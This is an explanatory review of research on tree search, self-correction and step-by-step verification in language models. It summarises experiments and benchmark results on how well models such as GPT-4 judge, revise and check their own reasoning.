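Being able to backtrack mattered most. Pruning helped on the whole, so GPT-4's judgements were useful, but some of them hurt the search. Without pruning, the search came across the right solution to four puzzles (though it output only one of them), including three that the pruned search had failed to solve. Crosswords use rare words, and GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct ones. For example, it took "agend", an old form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". A false rejection like this is serious in a depth-first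 search because it cuts off every solution that contains the word.

On easier questions, the search had little to add. In a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, it raised GPT-4's score from 86% to 90%.

### How accurate the judge has to be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how good a judge has to be for tree search to be worth running. They compared tree search with re-ranking, in which a model writes five complete answers and the judge picks one. They also tested iterative correction, in which the model revises its best answer for up to ten rounds. The open model CodeLlama-13B wrote all the answers as short programs, either database queries that answered a question or Python code that solved a GSM8K problem. Each step in the tree search was one line of Python or one clause of a query.

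The first experiments used a simulated judge with access to the right answers. It calculated a program's true score s, between 0 and 1, then returned s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. Raising τ made the judge more accurate without changing anything else. When τ was 0.8 or less, tree search did worse than both re-ranking and iterative correction. At 0.9, its results improved sharply and it began to beat them. Iterative correction usually did no better than re-ranking until the judge was perfect.

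Tree search probably needs a more accurate judge than re-ranking does, because it depends on more of the judge's verdicts, and wrong verdicts accumulate just as wrong steps do. As a rough estimate, if a search keeps one candidate and must choose correctly five times in a row, it succeeds 33% of the time with a judge that is right 80% of the time, and 59% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time. In re-ranking, a wrong verdict can only affect the choice among finished programs.

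Real judges were mostly not accurate enough. Given one correct and one incorrect program, GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time on both sets of database questions and 94% of the time on GSM8K. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so between 64% and 72% of the time. On database questions, its accuracy rose to about 90% when programs that failed to run were automatically given a score of zero and the judge could see the output of the others. Even then, the search gained nothing on the Spider set of database questions.

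| Judge | Re-ranking | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with programs run | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Simulated judge, always right | 71.0% | 76.2% |

CodeLlama's single most likely answer, with no judge, was right 62.3% of the time, so judging without running the programs lowered accuracy. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. On Bird, a harder set of database questions, tree search took 405 seconds per question with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, while re-ranking took 24 seconds.

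Chen and colleagues left GPT-4-Turbo, the only model with high enough accuracy on GSM8K, out of the full searches because of its cost. Unlike Tree of Thoughts, their search judged completed programs, because models had struggled to judge unfinished ones in early trials. CodeLlama completed each unfinished program several times, and the search judged the completed versions. Seeing that 4 and 6 can make 24 is much easier than seeing whether half a database query will turn out right, so GPT-4's success in the Game of 24 is a poor guide to how well it would judge partial work elsewhere.

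### Separate prompts for proposing, predicting and evaluating

In Tree of Thoughts, one prompt proposes a step and works out its result, and another judges whether the state is promising. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, divided the work more finely, using six prompts to GPT-4:

- The decomposer sets a subgoal.
- The actor proposes two moves.
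- The monitor checks them against the rules and sends illegal ones back.
- The predictor writes out the position after a move.
- The evaluator estimates how many moves remain.
- The orchestrator answers whether the position matches the current goal.

Code connects the prompts, looks two moves ahead and takes the move that leads to the best predicted position.

The main test was a version of Tower of Hanoi with numbers instead of disks and three lists instead of rods. The researchers changed the puzzle because GPT-4 might have seen solutions to the usual one in its training data. Only the last number in a list can move, and only to a list whose numbers are all smaller.

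| Method | Problems solved (three disks) | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked for a solution step by step | 11% | 30% |
| GPT-4 with two solved examples | 46% | 12% |
| GPT-4 with two examples that explain each move | 42% | 22% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 6% | 14% |
| Modular planner | 74% | 0% |
| Modular planner without subgoals | 50% | 0% |
| Modular planner without looking ahead | 32% | 0% |
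| Modular planner without the monitor | 27% | 31% |

With four disks, the planner solved 24% of the problems, and none of the other methods solved more than 5%.

The monitor made the largest difference. GPT-4 often broke the rules when it wrote out a whole solution, but it could recognise an illegal move when a separate prompt asked about that move alone. Mondal and colleagues also examined six problems that the planner failed in one run. The monitor and the predictor made no mistakes in these, whereas the actor and the evaluator made at least one in all six. So GPT-4 was reliable at judging whether a move was legal and less reliable at judging whether it was a good one. The monitor's prompt also spelled out how to check each rule, which made the check much more mechanical.

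The researchers supplied the subgoal strategy too. The decomposer's prompt explained that the smallest number (the largest disk) must reach its place first and described how to clear the way for it. This explanation was not enough by itself, since adding it to the prompt that gave examples with reasoning raised the score only from 42% to 50%. The evaluator's method, however, came from GPT-4. When asked for a way to estimate the remaining moves, it suggested adding up each number's distance from its final place.

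The full planner made about 149 calls per problem. Reusing the answers to repeated prompts cut this to 42 without reducing the success rate. Tree of Thoughts made 46 calls per problem and solved 6%, so the number of calls does not explain its lower success rate. One reason for the low score may be that every legal move in Tower of Hanoi can be undone, so no position is "impossible" and the evaluator has to judge how far away the goal is. That cannot be the whole explanation, since a version that used the planner's own prompts also solved only 6%.

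A later journal article on the planner, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, describes language models as often able to perform each of these functions separately but poor at coordinating them. In the planner, code did most of the coordinating. On a harder test, which involved moving goods between cities by truck and plane, the planner solved only 24% of the problems, compared with 17% for chain-of-thought prompting. It ran this test without looking ahead, which would have cost too much.

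### Whether newer models still gain from outside search

Tree of Thoughts fixes in advance how many candidates to keep and when to move on. *LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025) lets the model make more of these decisions. At each state, the model chooses whether to continue or jump to the best alternative it has set aside, while the scaffold lists the legal moves and stores the alternatives. The paper tests this on Countdown, which is like the Game of 24 but with a varying target and up to seven numbers. With GPT-4o, breadth-first search solved 82% of the games with three numbers, 9% with five and none with seven. Breadth-first search could not return to discarded candidates, and the methods that could go back solved every three-number game.

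In games with seven numbers, the best fixed method was Monte Carlo tree search, which uses a formula to balance following good branches against trying neglected ones. It solved about 33% of the games with GPT-4o and 41% with the reasoning model o3-mini. Letting the model decide when to switch raised these figures to 47% and 79%, so the stronger model gained far more from controlling the search. However, Herr and colleagues compared search methods only with each other, so their results do not show how well o3-mini would have done without a scaffold.

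Reasoning models also do something like a search within the text they generate. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examined reasoning text from o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and found that the models backtracked and checked results within a single chain of thought. In one case, Gemini made a mistake in a check and went back to the start.

Adding an external tree search to a reasoning model may not help. *HyPER* (2026) compared several methods on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, using a reasoning version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters and similar amounts of computing for each. Choosing the most common answer from several complete attempts scored 83.3%, while four tree searches over individual steps scored between 73.3% and 83.3%. *HyPER* attributes this to training, which has made these models good at producing one coherent chain of reasoning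 that the tree interrupts. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the largest gap is three problems, which is better evidence that the trees failed to help than that they did harm.

Outside search can still help smaller models, at least when they write out little of their reasoning. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode off, write many solutions to a competition problem and then repeatedly combine groups of them into new ones. With 85 calls per problem, it got 43.6% right, compared with about 31% for a single answer. They then trained the same model on records of successful runs to see whether it could do the whole process in one go, but its accuracy levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

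Gai and colleagues' theoretical explanation uses the problem of finding whether any route leads from one place to another on a map of one-way roads. A scaffold can solve this with a model that can only determine whether a road joins two given places. The code keeps a list of the places reached so far and calls the model to check for roads out of each, which takes at most N² calls for N places. Assuming a widely believed conjecture about the limits of shallow circuits, they prove that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot solve every such map by itself if its written working grows only with the logarithm of the map's size. The proof does not cover models that write much longer working, as reasoning models do. In an experiment on arithmetic expressions that take 20 steps to simplify, a small network matched its scaffolded version once it had learned to write out 19 of the steps.

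The same study includes QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model that its developers trained by reinforcement learning to write olympiad proofs. The scaffold gave it no clear gain with up to seven calls per problem but a clear gain with a much larger tree of 40 calls, so training had made only the small search redundant. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), finds that search helps mainly where something can check answers reliably, such as tests for a computer program. With a poor judge or an easy problem, it recommends re-ranking or a small vote instead. Loops that run outside the model are still used on very hard problems. Gai and colleagues point to early systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and to the research system Aletheia. These systems keep a set of candidate solutions, extend them and discard those that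 fail a check.

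## Tests of whether a model can correct its own finished answer

A tree search can drop a bad step before the answer is complete. Most people use language models without search code, so the obvious way for them to catch a mistake is to ask the model to review its answer. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether this works. GPT-4 mostly did worse after reviewing its own answers, while newer models improve a lot on some tasks and little or not at all on others.

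### Answer, review, answer again

Huang and colleagues tested intrinsic self-correction with three prompts. They asked the model a question, told it to review its answer and find problems with it, and then asked for a new answer based on the review. A second round repeats the review and the new answer, so a question takes one call without correction, three with one round and five with two.

In one example, GPT-3.5 corrects itself. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of her guests won't turn up. She has invited 16 people, and bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four missing guests and then also multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which gave 9 bags and $18. After reviewing its answer, it gave the correct total of $24. But the review misidentified the mistake, denying that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which the problem states. GPT-3.5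 seems to have reached the right answer by solving the problem again.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on samples of 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), and on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts.

| GPT-4 | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 95.5% | 82.0% | 49.0% |
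| After one round | 91.5% | 79.5% | 49.0% |
| After two rounds | 89.0% | 80.0% | 43.0% |
| When told which answers were wrong | 97.5% | 85.5% | 59.0% |

GPT-4 had 191 right answers on GSM8K at first and 13 fewer after two rounds of review. In the last row, the researchers used the answer key to protect right answers from revision, and GPT-4 fixed four of its nine mistakes. Without the key, it spoiled more answers than it fixed.

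The wording of the review prompt may have made the results worse, since an instruction to find problems implies that there are some. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA after one such review, probably because the test's wrong options are plausible enough to switch to. Huang and colleagues tried more neutral prompts with GPT-4-Turbo, but none improved its score. On GSM8K, it fell from 91.5% to 88.0% when the model was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 91.0% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain.

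They also ran two controls with GPT-3.5 to explain why earlier papers had reported gains. One control gave the competing methods equal numbers of answers. In a method called multi-agent debate, three copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, debate with nine answers per question scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%, so the debate itself doesn't explain the gain.

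For the other control, Huang and colleagues improved the first prompt. An earlier study had asked a model to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, then to find any it had missed. The first prompt didn't make clear that the model had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues repeated this, correction raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, the first text covered 81.8%, and correction lowered this to 75.1%. GPT-4's results don't depend on either control, because its accuracy fell even though correction used more calls.

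### GPT-4 as its own verifier

Much of the optimism about self-correction rests on the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. This is true for ordinary programs on many puzzles: confirming a finished sudoku takes far less work than solving it. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested whether it is also true for GPT-4. They used 100 problems from each of four puzzles:

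- Game of 24, with the same 100 hard games that Yao and colleagues used for Tree of Thoughts.
- Graph colouring, in which GPT-4 must colour a set of points, some of them joined by lines, so that no two joined points have the same colour.
- Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another.
- Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same puzzle with the names changed to hide what it is about. One of the actions is called "succumb".

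A program can check any answer to these puzzles, and each puzzle has so many possible answers that ruling out a few does not reveal the solution.

In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 writes a solution, then judges in a separate call whether it is correct and, if not, what is wrong with it. If GPT-4 accepts the solution, the scaffold outputs it. Otherwise the scaffold adds the solution and the criticism to the prompt and requests another attempt, for up to 15 rounds. In the external verifier condition, a program judges the solution instead, and GPT-4 is told only that its answer was wrong. In the resampling condition, GPT-4 gets no feedback. The scaffold sends the original prompt up to 15 times and stops when the external verifier accepts an answer.

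| Puzzle | Single attempt | Self-critique | External verifier | Resampling | GPT-4's false acceptances | GPT-4's false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

The last two columns give the share of wrong solutions that GPT-4 accepted and the share of correct solutions that it rejected. In graph colouring, it rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. The scaffold then prompted another attempt, and the final answer was often worse than the one rejected. GPT-4 judged colourings correctly 72% of the time, less than the 76% it would have scored by rejecting every one.

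In the Game of 24, GPT-4 judged answers fairly well but had few right answers to accept. If the rates in the table applied to its first attempts, it would accept about 4 right answers and 10 wrong ones in every 100 games. In Blocksworld, where its first attempts were right much more often, it would accept about 34 right plans and 11 wrong ones. This is probably why Blocksworld was the one puzzle on which self-critique helped. GPT-4's verdicts also did not always match its own arithmetic. Given expressions that all equalled 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% correct.

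Tree of Thoughts used GPT-4 as the judge and did far better on the same games, probably in part because self-critique stops at the first answer GPT-4 accepts.

Self-critique also did better than voting on Blocksworld. It was right 55% of the time, compared with 42% for the most common of 15 answers, although self-critique could use about twice as many calls. Voting did not help much on the other puzzles.

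Resampling did about as well as the external verifier's feedback in most of the puzzles, and better in Blocksworld. Most of the improvement therefore came from having many guesses and a program to recognise a right one. Stechly and colleagues also had the verifier describe the errors, and concluded that the content of the feedback made little difference. That conclusion fits three of the puzzles. In Blocksworld, though, pointing out the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, so GPT-4 could make good use of accurate criticism there, even though it couldn't produce criticism that accurate itself.

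### Why accurate models have more to lose

A revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls the share of wrong answers that a model repairs its recovery rate, and the share of right answers that it spoils its harm rate. If A is the accuracy of the first answers, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

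One model in the study, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, corrected 48% of its wrong answers on GSM8K and changed 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its first answers were 79.5% correct, so its accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points. A model with the same two rates and GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5% would lose nearly 2 points, because it would start with about 21 right answers for every wrong one. So GPT-4's decline on GSM8K does not mean that it was unusually bad at reviewing its work.

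Zhang tested 29 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on GSM8K and two sets of yes/no questions. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark. In a separate comparison of five review prompts, average accuracy fell with every prompt, but least with a neutral one. Prompts that pushed the models to switch answers led them to change more right answers to wrong ones, without correcting enough wrong answers to compensate.

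Some of the gains may only reflect poor first attempts. In Zhang's test, revision raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K from 17.4% to 43.0%. But *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that the same model got about 82% right at its first attempt on a sample from the same benchmark. Even the revised score in Zhang's test was far below what the model could do.

Even when a model can tell which of its answers are doubtful, it may not be able to fix them. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that models tested on a benchmark called MalAlgoQA revised their wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, but their accuracy did not improve. One model's score fell from 82.9% to 80.7% after it reviewed its answers. Telling it which answers were wrong raised its score only to 87.2%, so most of its errors remained.

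The few mistakes a strong model makes may also be harder to fix. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then tested them on the ones they got wrong. Li used one prompt to ask whether the solution was correct, and another to ask the model to check the solution and correct any errors.

| Model | First answers right | Number of errors | Errors recognised | Errors corrected |
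|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 57% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 82% | 27% |

The most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. Li suggests this happens because strong models make "deeper" errors. When the models classified their own mistakes, 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation errors, while 77% of DeepSeek-Chat's came from faulty logic or misreading the problem.

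This idea is plausible but has little evidence so far. DeepSeek-Chat corrected 5 of only 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval of 6% to 35% includes the rates for both of the other models. The problems that a strong model gets wrong are also likely to be harder, so a fairer test would compare the models on problems that they all got wrong. Li used only older models, and each model classified its own mistakes.

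Claude 3 Haiku corrected 29% of its errors even though it identified only 10% of them as errors when asked. Many of its corrections, like GPT-3.5's in the gift-bag problem, probably came from solving the problem again.

### Tasks where a second look helps

Blocksworld was the exception in the GPT-4 experiments, and newer models with a better prompt improved much more on it. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) used models from October 2024. The review prompt repeats the rules of the puzzle and tells the model to go through the plan one action at a time, check that the rules allow each action, and write out the resulting position. If the model rejects the plan, the next planning prompt includes the plan and the criticism. A program scored the final plans but gave the models no feedback.

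With up to ten rounds of self-correction, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 68% to 89.5%. On a hard set of delivery-planning problems, Gemini's accuracy rose from 18.9% to 32.8%. Taking the majority verdict from five reviews of each Blocksworld plan gave results close to those with a perfect external verifier.

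These gains are much larger than GPT-4's, probably in part because the prompt turns a judgement about a whole plan into a series of mechanical checks, as the monitor did in Mondal and colleagues' planner. People wrote that procedure, but a model still needed some ability to carry it out, since the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld with the same method. The figures compare several rounds of correction with a single attempt, so we cannot tell from them how well voting would have done with as many calls, although voting hardly helped GPT-4 on this puzzle.

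*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* compares tasks more systematically. One is SAT, in which the model must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula clause by clause. Another is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions whose answers can't be checked this way. The models answered, reviewed their answers and revised them once.

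| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | HLE, first answer | HLE, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (SAT), Gemini 2.5 Pro (HLE) | 97.0% | 100% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

On SAT, the models repaired many answers and spoiled very few. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced more than three-quarters of its right answers with wrong ones but offset the loss by getting other questions right, which looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. GPT-4 had earlier rejected nearly every right answer in graph colouring, which is about as easy to check as SAT. Newer models seem to be much better at such mechanical checks, although the puzzles differ. The study has no comparison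 with voting, so some of the smaller gains may come simply from calling the model again.

A second attempt can also make results worse on tasks where no answer is clearly right. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick out certain words. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time, and its scores fell.

Tie and colleagues tested a range of correction methods on models from GPT-3.5 to o3-mini. In one, called Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions that would expose errors in its draft, answers them and then revises. Using this method on three hard benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 41% of its wrong answers but changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. On GSM8K, the method raised the average score across models from 86.5% to 92.2%, but a chain-of-thought prompt alone raised it to 92.0%.

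The largest gains were on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The average score rose from 18.6% to 40.7% with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its draft. But GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing would score 25%. A starting score below that suggests the first attempts had a problem besides the reasoning, such as the prompt or the answer format.

Tie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gain little from extra correction because they already check their work. Much of their evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model because it was trained partly on R1's outputs. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model in the usual sense, did improve with extra correction on most of the benchmarks. Their conclusion may be right, but this experiment is not strong evidence for it.

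### Errors that a model can recognise but does not report

Chat software labels each piece of text with its source, such as the user, a tool like a calculator, or the model itself. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether these labels affect how models treat mistakes. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own working and kept only the problems where the model carried on without correcting it. Then they told the model to audit its reasoning. In some runs they also repeated the claim, word for word, as a message from the user, a result from a tool or an entry in the system's memory. Another model judged whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

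Relabelling the claim as coming from outside the model significantly raised the rate of explicit correction in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On arithmetic problems, the rate under the most effective label rose from 40% to 90% for GPT-4o, from 53% to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0% to 87% for Llama 3.3 70B. Repeating the claim as another of the model's own thoughts raised the rate by only about 7 points, so repetition does not explain the effect.

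However, relabelling did not significantly improve the final answers. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim, so the label mostly changed whether they reported the error. Reporting it matters if a person or another program relies on the intermediate steps, but the label's effect does not explain why GPT-4's final answers got worse in the tests by Huang and colleagues and Stechly and colleagues. Relabelling would also be hard to use in practice, because someone must first find the faulty step. In this experiment, the researchers knew where it was because they had planted it.

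Chen and colleagues suggest that chat training gives models plenty of practice at responding to other people's claims but little at rejecting their own earlier text. Reasoning models may have less of this problem. In a small check with 57 trials, DeepSeek-R1 explicitly corrected the false claim every time, however the claim was labeled.

A model may also carry information about its mistakes that doesn't appear in its text. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions without writing out its reasoning, say whether each answer was correct, and then answer again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always chose the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the gain. But it judged 68% of its wrong answers to be correct, along with 98% of its right ones.

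The researchers then looked at Gemma's internal activity at the line break just after each answer, before the model had read the instruction to check it. They trained a simple classifier on this activity to predict which of the wrong answers that Gemma later changed would end up correct. Given one success and one failure, the classifier ranked them correctly 61% of the time, compared with 52% for the model's stated confidence and 50% for chance. In a similar test on the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, the classifier scored 77%. Both models' internal activity therefore contained some information about which errors they could fix, though the signal was weak for Gemma.

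Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the network uses this activity by scrambling its representation of the answer. This almost eliminated the network's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the normal activity only at the line break brought back about three-quarters of that ability. Removing only the activity at the line break had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

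In principle, a scaffold could request a revision only when confidence signals suggest that one is likely to help. Zhang tried this with signals from the first answer, such as the model's token probabilities. On yes/no reading questions, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But on a test of causal reasoning, the same approach blocked every useful revision by another Qwen model, which would have gained nearly 28 points by always revising. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, partly because the records do not always show that the selection rule was fixed before the evaluation.

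### Results from current models

Most of these experiments used models well behind the current frontier. The negative results on GPT-4 date from 2023 and early 2024, Bohnet and colleagues found gains with 2024 models, and Zhang left out commercial frontier models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model in the comparison of SAT and HLE, is from late 2025.

In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen recent GPT, Gemini and Grok models, including GPT-6 Astra. Each model had to choose the fastest of four designs for a system that runs language models. Engineers often use a simulator to predict which design will be fastest, and the researchers deliberately put a flaw in theirs. They wrote the problems in pairs, with the simulator picking the same design in both, but the flaw made that choice wrong in only one. A model that always followed the simulator would therefore score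 50%.

Each model chose a design and then reviewed its choice without new evidence. The review helped the strongest models return to sound recommendations they had abandoned, but it led several others to make new errors. It often did more to change how readily a model relied on the simulator than to improve the model's judgement. The review prompt also included a question about flaws in the simulator, which the first prompt had not mentioned, so that hint may explain some of the gains.

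After the review, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did nearly as well as they did with an accurate simulator, but GPT-6 Sol scored only 66% and Grok 4.7 only 67%. Hwang and colleagues found that to choose correctly, a model had to notice the flaw and also work out whether it mattered for that problem.

False rejections also remain common when current models write programs to check the work of AI agents. *VerifierBench* (2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra first among 19 models at this task. The programs rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid solutions, depending on which model had written them, but accepted only between 21% and 70% of valid ones. Checking an agent's work is different from reviewing one's own answer, and the rates are not directly comparable with GPT-4's. But a scaffold that relied on such a checker would send much correct work back for revision.

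## Tests of judging individual steps

A model may reject a whole answer without being able to identify the wrong step. Researchers reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could judge its own progress at each stage, which requires telling good steps from bad ones. The most direct test of this ability is to give a model a solution divided into numbered steps and ask for the first wrong one. GPT-4 did poorly on such tests, and reasoning models do much better. But nearly all of these tests use solutions that another model wrote, and judging a step seems to be harder for the model that just wrote it.

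### Finding the first wrong step

In one algebra problem, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The task is to find the numerator. This solution contains one planted error:

1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x / (3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. Multiplying out gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
4. So 5x = 6x − 7.
5. So x = 7.

The first wrong step is step 4, because 2 × 7 is 14. The line should read 5x = 6x − 14, which gives x = 14. Step 5 is harder to classify, since it follows correctly from step 4 but is false. Most benchmarks avoid this problem by testing only whether a model can find the first error. But *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses recent olympiad problems, counts every step that depends on a mistake as wrong, as a strict competition marker would.

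A model could do well on faulty solutions by being suspicious of everything, or on sound ones by accepting everything. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, use a score that penalises both. If a is the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the first error, and b is the share of sound solutions that it accepts, then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that accepts every solution has b = 100% but a = 0, so its F1 is zero. A model that accepts 90% of the sound solutions and finds the error in half of the faulty ones has an F1 of 64%.

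### Training GPT-4 to judge steps

One early approach was to train a separate model as the judge. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written. The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and the fraction problem above was among their examples. OpenAI mostly gave them wrong solutions that the current judge had rated highly, because the judge must have been wrong about at least one step in each.

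The result was a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution, so one doubtful step is enough to make the score low. A solution with four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2 scores about 0.19. For comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained an outcome reward model, which learned only from whether final answers were right.

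GPT-4 then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, and the process reward model picked the one with the highest score. Its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time, well ahead of both the outcome reward model and a majority vote. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller reward models that were both trained on the same solutions, and step labels still worked better.

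These reward models started from the base version of GPT-4, so pretraining had given the network enough knowledge of mathematics to learn to judge steps. But the training took a great many human labels, and the experiment does not show how well GPT-4 could judge steps without them. The experiment measured whether the reward models could pick a good solution, which is possible without knowing exactly where the bad ones go wrong.

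### GPT-4 and later models as judges

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested GPT-4 without special training. They collected 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of simple puzzle and marked the first mistake in each. For one puzzle, PaLM 2 had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" alphabetically, and the fourth step of its solution left out "hypochlorite". People without expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were.

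When GPT-4 saw the whole solution at once, it identified the step with the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, 39.8% of the time. Asking it for a yes or no on each step raised this to 52.9%, its best overall result. Asking it to reason about each step before answering gave 43.4% overall, with 91% on one type of puzzle and 10% on another.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata ran the same test on newer models. They compared the results with GPT-4's scores for judging a whole solution at once, which overstates the improvement on some puzzles. The table therefore also gives GPT-4's best score from any of the three methods.

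| Puzzle | GPT-4, whole solution | GPT-4, best method | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in the right order | 17.1% | 44.3% | 88.7% |
| Working out an order from clues | 40.7% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Arithmetic with several steps | 44.0% | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 62.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 44.3% | 64.3% |

Training for reasoning probably explains part of the gain. Two 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, one trained to reason at length and one not, did about equally well on arithmetic and tracking objects, but on sorting words the reasoning version scored 50.8% and the other scored 2.8%.

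Tyen and colleagues also tested whether one model, PaLM 2, could repair a mistake that someone else had found. A scaffold deleted the first wrong step, had PaLM 2 write a different one, and let it continue from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when the scaffold restarted from a random step. It also made up to 11% of the right answers wrong. Knowing the location helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the model's ability to correct mistakes. In simulations, the method corrected more answers than it spoiled on most puzzles once the location was right about 60% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 located mistakes less accurately than that.

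### Harder mathematics and newer benchmarks

ProcessBench uses harder problems. It has 3,400 solutions by Qwen and Llama models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first error in each. They found this difficult even with reference solutions, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few experts agreed.

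| Judge (F1 score) | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, a process reward model with automatic labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on OpenAI's human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
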